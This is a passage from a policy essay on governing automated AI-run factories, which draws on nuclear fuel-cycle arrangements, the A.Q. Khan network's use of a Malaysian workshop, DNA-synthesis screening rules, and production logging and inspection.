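Later attempts were more modest. In 2004 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked a group of experts to review them, and the group reported in *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005). Between 1975 and 1987 governments studied regional fuel centres, international storage of plutonium and guarantees of supply. Most of the ideas looked technically feasible, but none led to anything. The group thought this was mainly because governments could not agree on what a state had to promise before taking part. Demand for nuclear power also slowed, which made the ideas much less urgent.

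European companies achieved more, although for commercial reasons. According to Public Citizen, a US campaign group, the United States had a monopoly on enrichment in the West, and several European countries wanted to escape it. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded the enrichment company Urenco. France, which they had left out, set up a rival called Eurodif with Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran.

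Urenco separates political decisions from business ones. Under the Treaty of Almelo, a committee of the three governments decides on safeguards, secrecy, the suitability of customers, technology transfers and the sites of major plants. Managers decide the rest. Since a reorganisation in 1993, the company has concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands, and research and development in Germany. The treaty lets a member leave with a year's notice. According to the IAEA group, a departing member could keep its existing plant running but would struggle to make centrifuges for a new one.

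This is the most useful precedent for factories because it lets joint owners restrain one another without anyone having to detect a violation. One country might hold the AI models, another make the controllers, and a third build the machines, so that none of them could expand alone. The restraint lasts only while these functions stay separate, because a factory that can make its own controllers no longer needs the partner that supplied them.

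Eurodif had one plant, in France, and only France held the sensitive technology. The other members received enriched uranium in proportion to their investment. The IAEA group considered this the better model for preventing proliferation, but expected it to appeal mainly to states that wanted fuel and had little interest in the technology. Members could also be left with more enriched uranium than they needed if their plans changed. Italy could not use all of its 23% share. Iran had the same problem and got back most of its initial investment. Iranian officials, however, have since cited the episode as proof that a shareholder in a foreign plant may still end up without fuel.

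Joint ownership can also spread the knowledge it is supposed to restrict. In 1959 thirteen European countries founded Eurochemic to separate plutonium and uranium from spent fuel, and many of them wanted the expertise as much as the service. The plant in Belgium ran from 1966 to 1975. By then Europe had too much reprocessing capacity, and the members' chemical industries preferred their own projects. An international factory authority that trained engineers from every member state could spread expertise in the same way.

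### Selling machines without the knowledge

A maker can also place its machines in a customer's country and still keep the technology, as Urenco did when it expanded abroad. In 2005 its three governments and France signed the Treaty of Cardiff, under which Urenco and the French company Areva each own half of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC) (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). ETC holds the centrifuge know-how, and both owners may use its machines to enrich uranium. An earlier treaty with the United States, signed in 1992, allowed Urenco to build a plant in New Mexico. Such a plant is often called a black box, because the people who operate the centrifuges do not learn how to make them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has since adopted the idea as a rule. Its members should supply enrichment plants only to recipients that meet a list of conditions, beginning with membership of the NPT, and should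 try to supply them on terms that prevent copying.

These plants work commercially, but they are weak evidence that a sealed machine would keep its technology from a customer determined to get it. The United States and France already had nuclear weapons and their own enrichment technology. So did China, to which Russia has supplied centrifuge plants since the 1990s. No maker has yet tested a sealed centrifuge plant on a state that lacked the technology and wanted it for a weapon.

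The worst leak came from a subcontractor's employee, not a customer. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch firm that did engineering for Urenco's centrifuge programme. He took designs home, and they became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme. He later sold the technology abroad. Iran's enrichment plant also drew on Urenco blueprints, according to *Dangerous Liaisons*, an article in the magazine of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Keeping technology with the maker therefore protects it only as well as the maker's staff and subcontractors do. An automated maker would employ fewer people who could steal a design, but it would also hold more of its knowledge in files, which a thief can copy without anything going missing.

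Independent invention also limits the arrangement. Newer methods brought enrichment within reach of smaller and poorer countries. Governments had once assumed that only the richest industrial countries could afford it, as SIPRI notes in a survey of the technology. Selling only sealed machines delays this kind of spread, and the delay may be very valuable, but the maker cannot make it permanent.

### Guaranteed supply and the fuel bank

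States are more likely to give up a technology if they trust somebody to sell them its product. Much of the nuclear discussion has therefore been about guaranteeing supply. The Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011) lists several proposals, including a US fuel reserve, a Russian-led enrichment centre at Angarsk in Siberia and a German plan for a "multilateral enrichment sanctuary". The sanctuary, which was never built, would have been an enrichment plant on territory that the host country had placed under IAEA administration.

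The fuel bank got further. The IAEA group had suggested that the agency could guarantee supply to states in good standing whose normal contracts had broken down for political reasons. In return, a state would probably have to give up enrichment and accept stricter inspections. The group warned that any release of fuel would need approval from the agency's Board of Governors, so a customer worried about one unfriendly government would depend on the 35 governments on the board. Somebody would also have to pay for idle stock or capacity. The agency opened its bank in Kazakhstan in 2017 and filled it in 2019 with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough for one large reactor. The final terms were milder than the group had expected, because a customer does not have to give up enrichment.

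No state drew on the bank in its first years, perhaps because the ordinary market worked, as the group had expected. In 2005 the world's enrichment capacity was 50 million units of separative work a year, the industry's measure of output, against a demand of about 38 million. But the bank has not visibly persuaded any state to abandon enrichment. Its main achievement has been to weaken one argument for national plants, that foreign suppliers could cut a country off without warning.

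A similar bank for factories would have to reserve production time, preferably in several countries, instead of storing goods. Low-enriched uranium is uniform and keeps for decades, so a warehouse of it can meet almost any customer's need, but factory customers would want thousands of different things, and nobody can stockpile them all. The guarantee should be for a percentage of production time, like the Eurodif shares, because a fixed quantity would soon be worth little if factories multiplied.

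### Few owners or many

With few owners, a regime can refuse a dangerous customer and expect the refusal to hold. Inspectors with a fixed budget can also watch each site more closely. Even if each owner poses a small risk, the combined risk can be large with a fairly modest number of owners. Suppose that each owner has a 1% chance per year of leaking the technology or supplying a customer it should refuse, and that the owners fail independently. The chance of at least one failure in 20 years is then 1 − 0.99^(20n), where n is the number of owners. This is 18% for one owner, 63% for five and 98% for twenty. The 1% is invented, and real failures would not be independent, since one leak can cause others.

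But the owners themselves could also be a danger. Someone who owned most factories might be able to use them to rule others. A company that controls much of the world's uranium enrichment cannot do this, because enriched uranium is a tiny part of what an economy makes.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that governments came to answer to their citizens partly because they have always needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Automated industry would supply revenue and weapons with few workers, and the weapons would need fewer and fewer soldiers. He points to governments that live on oil income, many of which largely ignore what their citizens want, and warns that full automation could put every state in that position. He also argues that a country with few people but a large automated industry could outgun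 a much more populous one, and that even a short head start would matter if output doubled roughly every year, as he estimates.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises a similar worry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists a "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligent AI among the main dangers. In the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. They see reasons why authoritarian governments might be better placed to build factories, so such a government could lose the AI race and still win the industrial one. If that is right, a democracy cannot assume that it would trust the few owners in a regime that concentrates ownership.

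The oil comparison is inconclusive. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and they survived the income. The effect of new revenue on a government seems to depend a good deal on its existing institutions. But Norway still needed people to staff its offices, hospitals and army, and full automation would remove much of that need too. Binder does not regard the outcome as inevitable.

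The right number of owners depends largely on how much of a country's output they control. When a few licensed owners make 2% of its goods, concentration of power is a weak objection to having so few, and the risk of leaks is a strong objection to adding more. At 80%, I expect most people would consider the first objection strong and the second weak. A regime could therefore begin with few owners and set in advance the share of output at which an owner must sell factories or accept new partners. It would have to enforce that limit before the owner became powerful enough to refuse.

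Spreading ownership is the most common reply to the danger of domination. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends distributing data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. For a non-proliferation regime, much depends on what is spread. Giving twenty owners complete factories creates twenty possible sources of a leak. If three countries each hold one indispensable function, as in Urenco, none of them can act alone, and there are far fewer complete copies of the technology. But any one of them can stop production for everybody, including customers who have done nothing wrong.

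Outside auditors would help to expose abuse early, and Urenco's government committee is a precedent for oversight by people who do not run the business. But auditors can't stop an owner, and an owner that no longer fears its neighbours or its citizens can expel the auditors. Guaranteeing people access to the factories' output has a similar limit. It protects them against poverty, but it protects their political power only if they can enforce the guarantee themselves. Several Gulf monarchies, for example, share their oil wealth generously with their citizens but give them little say in government.

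### When the owner is a state that wants a weapon

In every arrangement, the factories stand on some state's territory. The IAEA group called it "breakout" when a host state expels the foreign staff, leaves the NPT and runs a shared plant for itself. It proposed responses from the plant's other owners, the IAEA, the members of the NPT and the UN Security Council. It also advised partners to agree in writing beforehand on what counts as a violation, who decides whether one has occurred and what the partners may then do on their own.

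Iran has been the longest test of the upper levels. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002 and IAEA inspectors found that Iran had broken its obligations. The agency has no power to punish a state, so it reported the case to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015, Iran agreed with six powers to limit its programme and accept close monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran at first kept to the limits, then exceeded them in stages. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could then no longer account for its highly enriched uranium.

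Enforcement restrained Iran for a time, when the major powers agreed and offered something in return. But it was slow, and it weakened when one of those powers changed its policy. A delay of thirteen years would be far too long if the country being regulated might double its industry many times in that period.

Other cases ended more definitely. Inspectors dismantled Iraq's secret programme in the 1990s, but only after Iraq had lost a war. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, tested a weapon in 2006 and has kept its arsenal despite heavy sanctions. Its programme also became harder to verify when it added enrichment to its plutonium work. The Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program* points out that monitoring a freeze on enrichment would raise different problems from monitoring the known reactors and reprocessing plant. Centrifuge plants are easier to hide than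 reactors, and automated factories could be even harder to identify because they would look much like other industrial buildings.

Enforcement against a great power is weak. Russia stopped US inspections under New START, the treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and suspended its participation in 2023. The United States withdrew the visas of Russian inspectors, according to Wasil and colleagues. As a permanent member of the Security Council, Russia could have vetoed any stronger response there. A factory regime would be no easier to enforce against an owner with a veto, and most of the states likely to own the first factories either have one or are close allies of a state that does.

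Pressure has worked best on states that needed something from the country applying it. In the 1970s the United States persuaded South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on it for protection, to drop work that could have led to weapons. Automated factories would reduce this kind of dependence. A state that makes most of its own goods has less to fear from a trade embargo, and one that needs few workers has less to fear from the hardship an embargo causes. Such a state would still depend on others for any parts or services that its factories could not produce. Its suppliers could cut these off within days, without a UN Security Council vote, if they were willing to lose a customer. This would not work against a state that made those inputs itself.

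### Whether excluded states would accept the bargain

Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Many states without nuclear weapons regard this right as part of what they received for renouncing them. By 2005 they were complaining that suppliers kept adding restrictions while the nuclear-weapon states made too little progress towards disarmament. The IAEA group concluded that a binding rule against national enrichment plants would change the treaty's bargain. States without weapons would probably accept it only if it applied to everyone and followed further steps towards disarmament. The group therefore recommended voluntary arrangements.

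Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, observes that the spread of enrichment and reprocessing worried not only weapon states but also non-weapon states that wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and organisations that promoted nuclear energy. Some states have accepted limits when the offer was good enough. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates, which had no enrichment or reprocessing, agreed with the United States to forgo both. It later bought four power reactors from South Korea that it could not have built itself. Iran, which had already invested heavily in enrichment, refused similar demands for years.

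Factories would be a much harder case than uranium enrichment. A country can prosper without enriching uranium, since it can buy fuel from several suppliers or generate its electricity in other ways. A country without automated factories might have to import most of its goods from the countries that had them, at prices its own industry could not match. Binder thinks that even a ban agreed between the United States and China would fail, because they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI, and some government would always be tempted by the profits. Unlike a ban, a regime that shared the output would weaken the temptation, but only if the share were worth more than what an excluded state could expect from its own factories after a few years of effort.

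A serious offer to the states excluded from ownership would have to include a percentage of the factories' capacity, at least two independent suppliers, and published grounds for refusal that no single supplier could change. It would also have to subject the owners to the same inspections as everyone else. The owners would probably resist the inspections most, but the excluded states would probably insist on them, judging by the dispute over the NPT.

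Letting the maker keep the technology is the easiest of the four arrangements to start with, because a few supplier states can adopt it without a world treaty. I would combine it with Urenco's division of functions among countries, and give customers Eurodif-style shares in the output. An international authority would treat states more equally, but governments failed to create one in 1946, when there were few dangerous plants and only one country had the bomb. States also need to settle the terms early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that agreements to share power may be feasible only before AI transforms research and industry. The first factory owners will probably still need other countries' chips, controllers and precision parts, and those countries can demand a share in return for as long as that lasts.

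## Vetting customers and their orders

Customer vetting means that a factory's owner checks who is ordering, for whom and for what purpose before accepting an order. Exporters of sensitive goods and many makers of synthetic DNA already do this. Vetting restrains only customers who need someone else's factory, so it has little effect on a state that owns factories and vets its own orders.

### The procedure

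A supplier that took vetting seriously would go through five steps.

1. Identify the customer and its owners. The supplier confirms that the company exists, finds out who owns and runs it, and compares the names with government lists of known weapons buyers. A company founded last month, or one that shares an address with a listed firm, needs a closer look.
2. Establish the end user and the purpose. Many buyers are traders, so the supplier asks who will finally use the goods, where, and in what equipment. It then checks the answer with someone other than the buyer.
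3. Screen the order itself. Software or an engineer compares the design with sensitive items, whatever the customer has said about it.
4. Refer doubtful cases. A specialist reviews the order before production starts and, if doubts remain, asks the export-control authority.
5. Share refusals. The supplier tells other suppliers, or a body that serves them all, whom it turned away and why.

Most of these steps exist in some form for exports. *Pakistan Due Diligence Guidance*, from the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS), advises exporters to screen customers against a consolidated government list. The bureau can also tell an individual exporter that a particular sale needs a licence. *Chitron Revisited*, advice to exporters from the law firm Hinckley Allen, recommends asking about the end user and end use of controlled items even when the sale is domestic. Domestic sales would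 matter more for automated factories, because a customer could order a machine from a factory in its own country and no customs officer would see it.

Governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group already tell each other when they deny an export, so that the buyer cannot simply try the next country, and they exchange information on suspicious end users (Blackford, 2005, *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*). But each government still makes its own decision, and those with weaker intelligence services may not learn enough about a buyer to refuse the export.

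Customers can also lie at every step, so a statement of end use is worth little until somebody has verified it. In 2020 the United States put a trading company in the United Arab Emirates on its list of restricted buyers for trying to obtain American goods for Pakistan's unsafeguarded nuclear programme. The company had given officials false information during an end-use check, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Sidestepping Sanctions*.

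### Scomi Precision Engineering

The best-documented case of a contract manufacturer drawn into a nuclear programme began in 1997, when Libya asked Abdul Qadeer Khan for help with uranium enrichment. Khan's network agreed to supply a plant of 10,000 centrifuges, which needed roughly a million parts, according to *AQ Khan Redux*, an article from RUSI, a London defence institute. The network could not buy or make so many parts in one place.

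Khan's agent was Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had earlier sold air conditioning to Khan's laboratory in Pakistan. In 2001 Tahir proposed that the Malaysian company Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) make components that he described as parts for the oil and gas industry, according to a report by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004). SCOPE, a subsidiary of the oil-services firm Scomi Group, had about 30 permanent staff and a factory in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur.

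The buyer was Gulf Technical Industries, a Dubai company, and the Taipei Times reported that the contract was worth 3.4 million US dollars (about 13 million ringgit). According to Dawn, SCOPE's factory manager said the company had set up the factory specifically for this order, which made up 80% of turnover in its first year of operation. The customer supplied the drawings.

Tahir also supplied a technical consultant, the Swiss engineer Urs Tinner, who chose and installed machines that he bought largely through his father's and brother's businesses. Staff told the police that Tinner took back each drawing once a component was finished and deleted the copies on the factory's computers. They believed his explanation that he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file, as Malaysiakini's *Secretive Swiss consultant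 kept Scope in the dark* recounts.

SCOPE made 14 types of component and sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The Scomi Group said the shipments went to Gulf Technical Industries, but the police found that all four had gone to another Dubai firm, Aryash Trading Company. The police also found an August 2002 delivery note for goods that were addressed to Gulf Technical Industries but that Tinner had redirected to a third Dubai firm.

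On 4 October 2003 the authorities at the Italian port of Taranto searched the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship on its way to Libya, and confiscated five containers. Some of the goods were in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. According to RUSI, these goods were part of the factory's fourth shipment. Officers of the CIA and MI6, the American and British intelligence services, told the Malaysian police about this in November.

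The prime minister, whose son was the Scomi Group's largest shareholder, promised an investigation "without fear or favour". In February 2004 the police concluded that SCOPE's managers had not known what the parts were for and that the firm had broken no Malaysian law. They had shown photographs of the seized parts to experts at Malaysia's nuclear licensing board and nuclear research institute, who found it difficult to confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. But American and European officials told reporters that the parts were highly sophisticated and had few uses outside enrichment.

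The United States later reached a different conclusion about one executive. In January 2009, the State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009) announced sanctions on 13 people and three companies connected with the network. One of the 13 was Shah Hakim Zain, whom The Star identifies as chief executive of the parent company, the Scomi Group. The Federal Register (2009) printed the official finding that he and others had contributed "materially and with requisite knowledge" to a state's attempt to acquire nuclear weapons or unsafeguarded material for them. The State Department's announcement gave no evidence about him individually. Its *Lifting of Sanctions on Person Associated With the A.Q. Khan Nuclear Procurement* (2011) ended the sanctions on him in July 2011 without giving a reason. The public record therefore leaves open whether anyone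 in charge at Scomi knew.

### Which check would have caught the order

SCOPE did not vet its customer. A Scomi spokeswoman told reporters that the company ran no background checks on clients and did not ask what its products were for. It relied on a contract clause that indemnified it against illegal activity. She said the buyer had never stated a purpose. The factory manager said the buyer had mentioned oil and gas, but nobody at SCOPE checked whether that was true.

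Checking the customer's identity would probably not have been enough. Gulf Technical Industries was a real company, and Malaysia did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so its government did not receive the members' warnings. Tahir also had personal ties to the Scomi Group. Malaysiakini cites a New York Times report that he had befriended the main shareholder in the 1990s and had acquired a stake in the company through his wife, who later gave it up. A supplier is unlikely to investigate its owner's friend thoroughly. According to *Exploring the use of ‘third countries’ in proliferation networks* (Salisbury, 2018), personal connections often matter as much as weak regulation when a procurement network chooses a country.

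Asking about the end user had the best chance of working. SCOPE could have asked which oil or gas company would use the parts and in what equipment, and then called that company. Tahir would have needed an accomplice at that company or a better story. SCOPE's paperwork also showed goods going to firms other than the buyer, which was a reason to ask again. Tahir might still have found a convincing front company, since such networks work through third countries mainly to hide the end user from manufacturers and officials.

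Whether a check of the drawings would have worked depends on who looked at them. SCOPE's engineers lacked the expertise to know what they were making. The Malaysian nuclear experts did not recognise the parts from photographs, and the licensing board said that nobody could identify the device without seeing a significant portion of the assembly. Blackford writes that SCOPE's contract covered only about 15% of the components that the network meant to supply to Libya. But officials from countries that knew centrifuges well apparently had little doubt. An engineer from one of those countries might well have recognised the parts from all 14 drawings.

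An automated factory could do better here if customers ordered finished machines. Assembling and testing them would require information about how the parts fit together, which SCOPE never had. But a customer who ordered only loose parts would reveal no more than Tahir did.

SCOPE's staff had several reasons to refer the order to someone else. The customer wanted a new factory for a one-off job, sent its own consultant, and let him remove every drawing. Each has an innocent explanation, but together they are unusual. A referral in 2002 would still have reached Malaysian officials who had no legal power over the parts and could not have identified them. Malaysia adopted comprehensive export controls only in 2010. In 2003, by contrast, German authorities had both the legal power to stop a shipment of aluminium tubing to North Korea and a reason to suspect the customer. They stopped it although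 the tubing fell below the Nuclear Suppliers Group's threshold. Blackford cites this as a success for catch-all controls.

Sharing records of accepted orders might have helped. The network also bought from suppliers in Europe and Turkey, some of whom did not know what they were supplying. Someone who could see all those orders together would have had a much better chance of recognising a centrifuge plant than any one workshop did. Sharing only refusals would not have helped, because nobody is known to have refused this order.

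Intelligence services found the parts after SCOPE had shipped them. Checking the end user was the cheapest measure that might have worked, but SCOPE had little reason to do it when one customer provided most of its revenue. The spokeswoman said afterwards that the company would have no reason to turn down a similar order. If the US finding about the chief executive was right, a check that his own group controlled would have been useless. A factory regime should therefore give the final decision on doubtful orders to somebody whose income does not depend on accepting them.

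### How DNA suppliers screen orders

DNA synthesis companies face a similar problem. A customer sends a file containing a genetic sequence, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes the usual check, in which the company compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, considers whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. Many large companies do this voluntarily, but a dangerous order can still get through if a single supplier is careless.

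The US government first tried to spread the practice through research funding. Under ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, scientists with federal life-science grants had to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington security organisation. The government is phasing it in until October 2027.

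Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a genetic sequence), and keep records for at least eight years. They must also report flagged orders, and the screening software sends its own reports directly to federal authorities such as the FBI so that a supplier cannot quietly overlook one. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory and will have to screen jobs themselves. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years.

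The testing is the most useful part for a factory regime. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely certified themselves. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, will test both the screening software and the suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. This is necessary because earlier tests found weaknesses that written policies would not have revealed. In 2023, with the FBI's knowledge, Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that toxins redesigned with AI had passed several screening programs. After developers improved them, the programs caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

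The policy still has large gaps. It does not cover private laboratories and companies that take no federal money. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports other gaps that several specialists described to *Science*. Esvelt objected that suppliers need not screen short sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, and that there are other ways to alter DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money for so much work in so little time.

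Congress could extend the duty to every supplier, and members of both parties have introduced bills to do so. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* (2026) reports that scientists, former officials and the heads of leading AI companies called for such a law in June 2026. Large synthesis companies also support legislation, because careful firms now compete with firms that save money by not checking. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), by ARI, an American advocacy group that favours mandatory screening, cites a British estimate that each pound spent on screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits. The exact figure deserves little weight, since it must rest on a guess about how often screening would prevent a disaster, but free software has made compliance cheaper.

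A national law would not cover foreign suppliers, and about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening anyway if the United States makes it a condition of selling there. A group of countries that bought a large share of the output of automated factories could set the same condition, but it would not work on a factory that sold mainly to customers elsewhere.

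Factory orders would be harder to screen than DNA orders. Every DNA sequence uses the same few letters, and biologists have published the genomes of most dangerous pathogens, so software can compare an order with known sequences. Mechanical designs come in many formats, and the same part may go into a pump or a centrifuge. A database of sensitive designs would also be useful to the people it was meant to stop. SecureDNA, a free DNA screening service, partly solves this problem by using encryption to compare an order with its database without revealing either to the other side. A similar service for factories could protect both the sensitive designs and the customers' trade secrets.

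AI makes lists of known designs less useful for screening both DNA orders and factory orders. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram 2026) reported in October that the US standard would soon require suppliers to judge sequences by what they do as well as by what they resemble, but that the promised guidance had not appeared. Factories would also need to judge components by what they do, because an AI system could design one that did a familiar job but looked unlike anything in a database. Predicting a machine part's function without seeing the rest of the machine may be even harder than predicting a gene's.

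### Cloud computing and online workshops

Governments first imposed know-your-customer rules on banks, to stop money laundering. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed similar rules for cloud computing, the renting of computers over the internet. The rules would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, including those who came through resellers, and to report any that trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. A year later, before the department had made the rules final, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind them.

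Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who study AI policy, had proposed a narrower scheme in 2023. Cloud companies would check only customers who used more than a set amount of computing power, which would keep the number of checks small and leave ordinary users unaffected. But size is a poorer guide to risk for factory orders than for computing. A small order may matter more to a weapon programme than a large one, and even SCOPE's contract was modest by the standards of the oil industry. A factory regime could exempt low-risk categories of product, such as furniture, but not small orders in general.

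Online manufacturing platforms work more like an automated factory would. Companies such as Xometry and Protolabs take a design file from a customer and quote a price, often within minutes. Xometry passes most of its work to a network of independent workshops. The platforms' terms generally require customers to obey export laws and declare controlled designs, and many platforms refuse to make firearm parts. These terms put much of the duty on the customer. They may protect the platform in court, as SCOPE's indemnity clause was meant to do, but a dishonest customer can simply agree to them.

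Platforms could nonetheless vet orders better than SCOPE did. A platform sees what a customer has ordered from hundreds of workshops, and it can afford specialists that a workshop with 30 employees cannot. It could compare a new order with the customer's earlier ones and ask who the end user was if the orders together could make something sensitive. The workshops that cut the parts would know even less than SCOPE did, since many never deal with the customer, so a platform could not rely on them to make these checks.

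### The cost of false alarms

Almost all orders are innocent, so even an accurate screen flags mostly innocent customers. Suppose, for illustration, that a group of factories receives 10 million orders a year and 20 of them are for a weapon programme. The screen flags 95% of the illicit orders and 0.5% of the innocent ones.

- Illicit orders flagged: 20 × 0.95 = 19
- Innocent orders flagged: 9,999,980 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000
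- Share of flags that are illicit: 19 ÷ 50,019 ≈ 0.04%, or about one in 2,600
- Review time at two hours a flag: about 100,000 hours, or 56 full-time reviewers who each work 1,800 hours a year

At 100 dollars an hour, 56 reviewers would cost a business with 10 million orders about 10 million dollars a year, or only one dollar per order. Keeping the reviewers alert is a bigger problem than paying them. Each would handle around 900 flags a year and see a real case about once every three years. After hundreds of false alarms, a tired reviewer may approve a dangerous order. Test orders like those NIST will use on DNA suppliers would help, because reviewers would see dangerous orders regularly and managers would learn how many the reviewers missed.

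The table shows how better screening and shared records change the result. The cases with shared records assume that software using a common register of verified customers clears 80% of the false alarms, but also clears one illicit order by mistake.

| Case | Illicit orders sent to reviewers | False alarms | Reviewers needed | False alarms per illicit order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 19 | 50,000 | 56 | 2,600 |
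| Screen flags 99% of illicit orders | 19.8 | 50,000 | 56 | 2,500 |
| Screen flags 0.05% of innocent orders | 19 | 5,000 | 6 | 260 |
| Shared customer records | 18 | 10,000 | 11 | 560 |
| Shared records and the 0.05% rate | 18 | 1,000 | 1 | 56 |

Reducing false alarms saves far more work than catching a few more illicit orders. But the case in the table with the fewest reviewers misses one more illicit order than the starting case, and a regime meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons should probably pay for the extra reviewers. The assumption that the screen catches 95% of illicit orders is also optimistic. Nobody has measured how well software recognises weapon-related machine parts, and the Malaysian experts' difficulty with the photographs suggests that the rate could be much lower. At 50%, the screen would miss ten of the 20 illicit orders and still need 56 reviewers.

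Sharing refusals also helps stop a rejected buyer from trying other suppliers until one accepts. If each supplier independently has a 5% chance of missing an illicit order, the chance that at least one of n suppliers accepts it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for five suppliers and 40% for ten. If all suppliers respect the first refusal, the chance stays at 5%. But an innocent customer refused once could then lose access to every factory, so customers should be able to appeal to an independent reviewer who decides within days.

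Linking orders from the same programme could help even more. A programme that needs many parts has to place many orders, and each is a chance to discover it. If screening caught only 10% of illicit orders, a programme that placed 20 of them would have an 88% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). The real chance would be lower, since a buyer who deceives one supplier with a cover story may deceive the others with it too. After catching one order, investigators could trace the rest if suppliers had kept records and the orders could be connected to the same buyer. Khan's network used several buyers and suppliers in several countries, so a register that matched orders only by the customer's name would have missed much of it. Investigators would also have to compare the products, the delivery addresses and the people behind the companies.

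## Logging what factories make and inspecting the record

Vetting before production fails if a customer lies convincingly or if the factory's owner wants the forbidden product. A usage log, which records what a factory made, when and for whom, would give inspectors something to check afterwards. At SCOPE, the Malaysian police could still read delivery notes, but the drawings were gone.

### What a log would contain and who would keep it

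No arms-control treaty requires a full production log from ordinary factories. A useful log would need at least five kinds of entry, because an owner could falsify any one of them fairly easily.

| Entry | What it records | How an inspector could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The exact file for each product | Measure a finished product | One part can serve many purposes |
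| Machine instructions | The program each machine ran, and when | Sensors on the machine | Someone has to work out the part from the program |
| Material | What came in, went out and became scrap | Suppliers' invoices and weighing | Small losses disappear in measurement error |
| Energy | Electricity used by each machine | The power company's meter | Different jobs can use the same amount |
| Customer | Buyer, end user and delivery address | Carriers' records and calls to the end user | Front companies |

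Manufacturers already collect much of this data for their own purposes. Hoffman and Volpe (2018), in *Internet of Nuclear Things*, reported that makers of metal printers had built in sensors that sent back operating data, and suggested that suppliers could use such data to check who was using a sensitive machine and for what. Their second article, *An Internet of Nuclear Things*, reported that General Electric planned to give each new jet engine a "digital twin", a computer model created during production and updated by sensors in flight. These companies want accurate data, but an owner with something to hide would have a reason to interfere with the sensors.

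The factory's owner could keep the readable log, with an encrypted copy stored elsewhere. Opening the copy would take two keys, one held by the inspectors and one by an independent official. For a state-owned factory, the copy would have to be in another country. This arrangement would be better than having a single party keep the log. If only the owner keeps it, the owner can delete it. If the machine's maker keeps it, the maker learns the secrets of every customer, some of whom may be competitors. A central archive run by inspectors would hold instructions for making sensitive parts, so it would attract thieves.

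### Proving that nothing else was made

An inspector can confirm what a factory made by picking a finished product, measuring it, and tracing its log entries from the raw metal to the customer. Confirming that the factory made nothing else is much harder. Sampling the log cannot reveal a job that nobody entered, so the inspector also has to check the log against totals from outside it.

1. Count the machines and compare their serial numbers with the makers' sales records.
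2. Add up each machine's hours of work, idleness and repair, and look for hours that the log does not explain.
3. Compare the material bought with the products, scrap and remaining stock.
4. Compare the electricity bill with the work in the log.
5. Arrive without warning and see whether the machines are doing what the log says.

These totals always leave some uncertainty. A factory with 200 machines has about 1.75 million machine-hours a year. If inspectors cannot explain 0.5% of them, the gap is 8,760 hours, enough for one machine to run all year. If the factory uses 10,000 tonnes of metal and the measurements are accurate to within 1%, inspectors could not be sure whether 100 tonnes had gone missing. IAEA inspectors draw up similar balances for uranium and plutonium, but those materials are scarce and valuable enough to justify far more careful measurement than steel.

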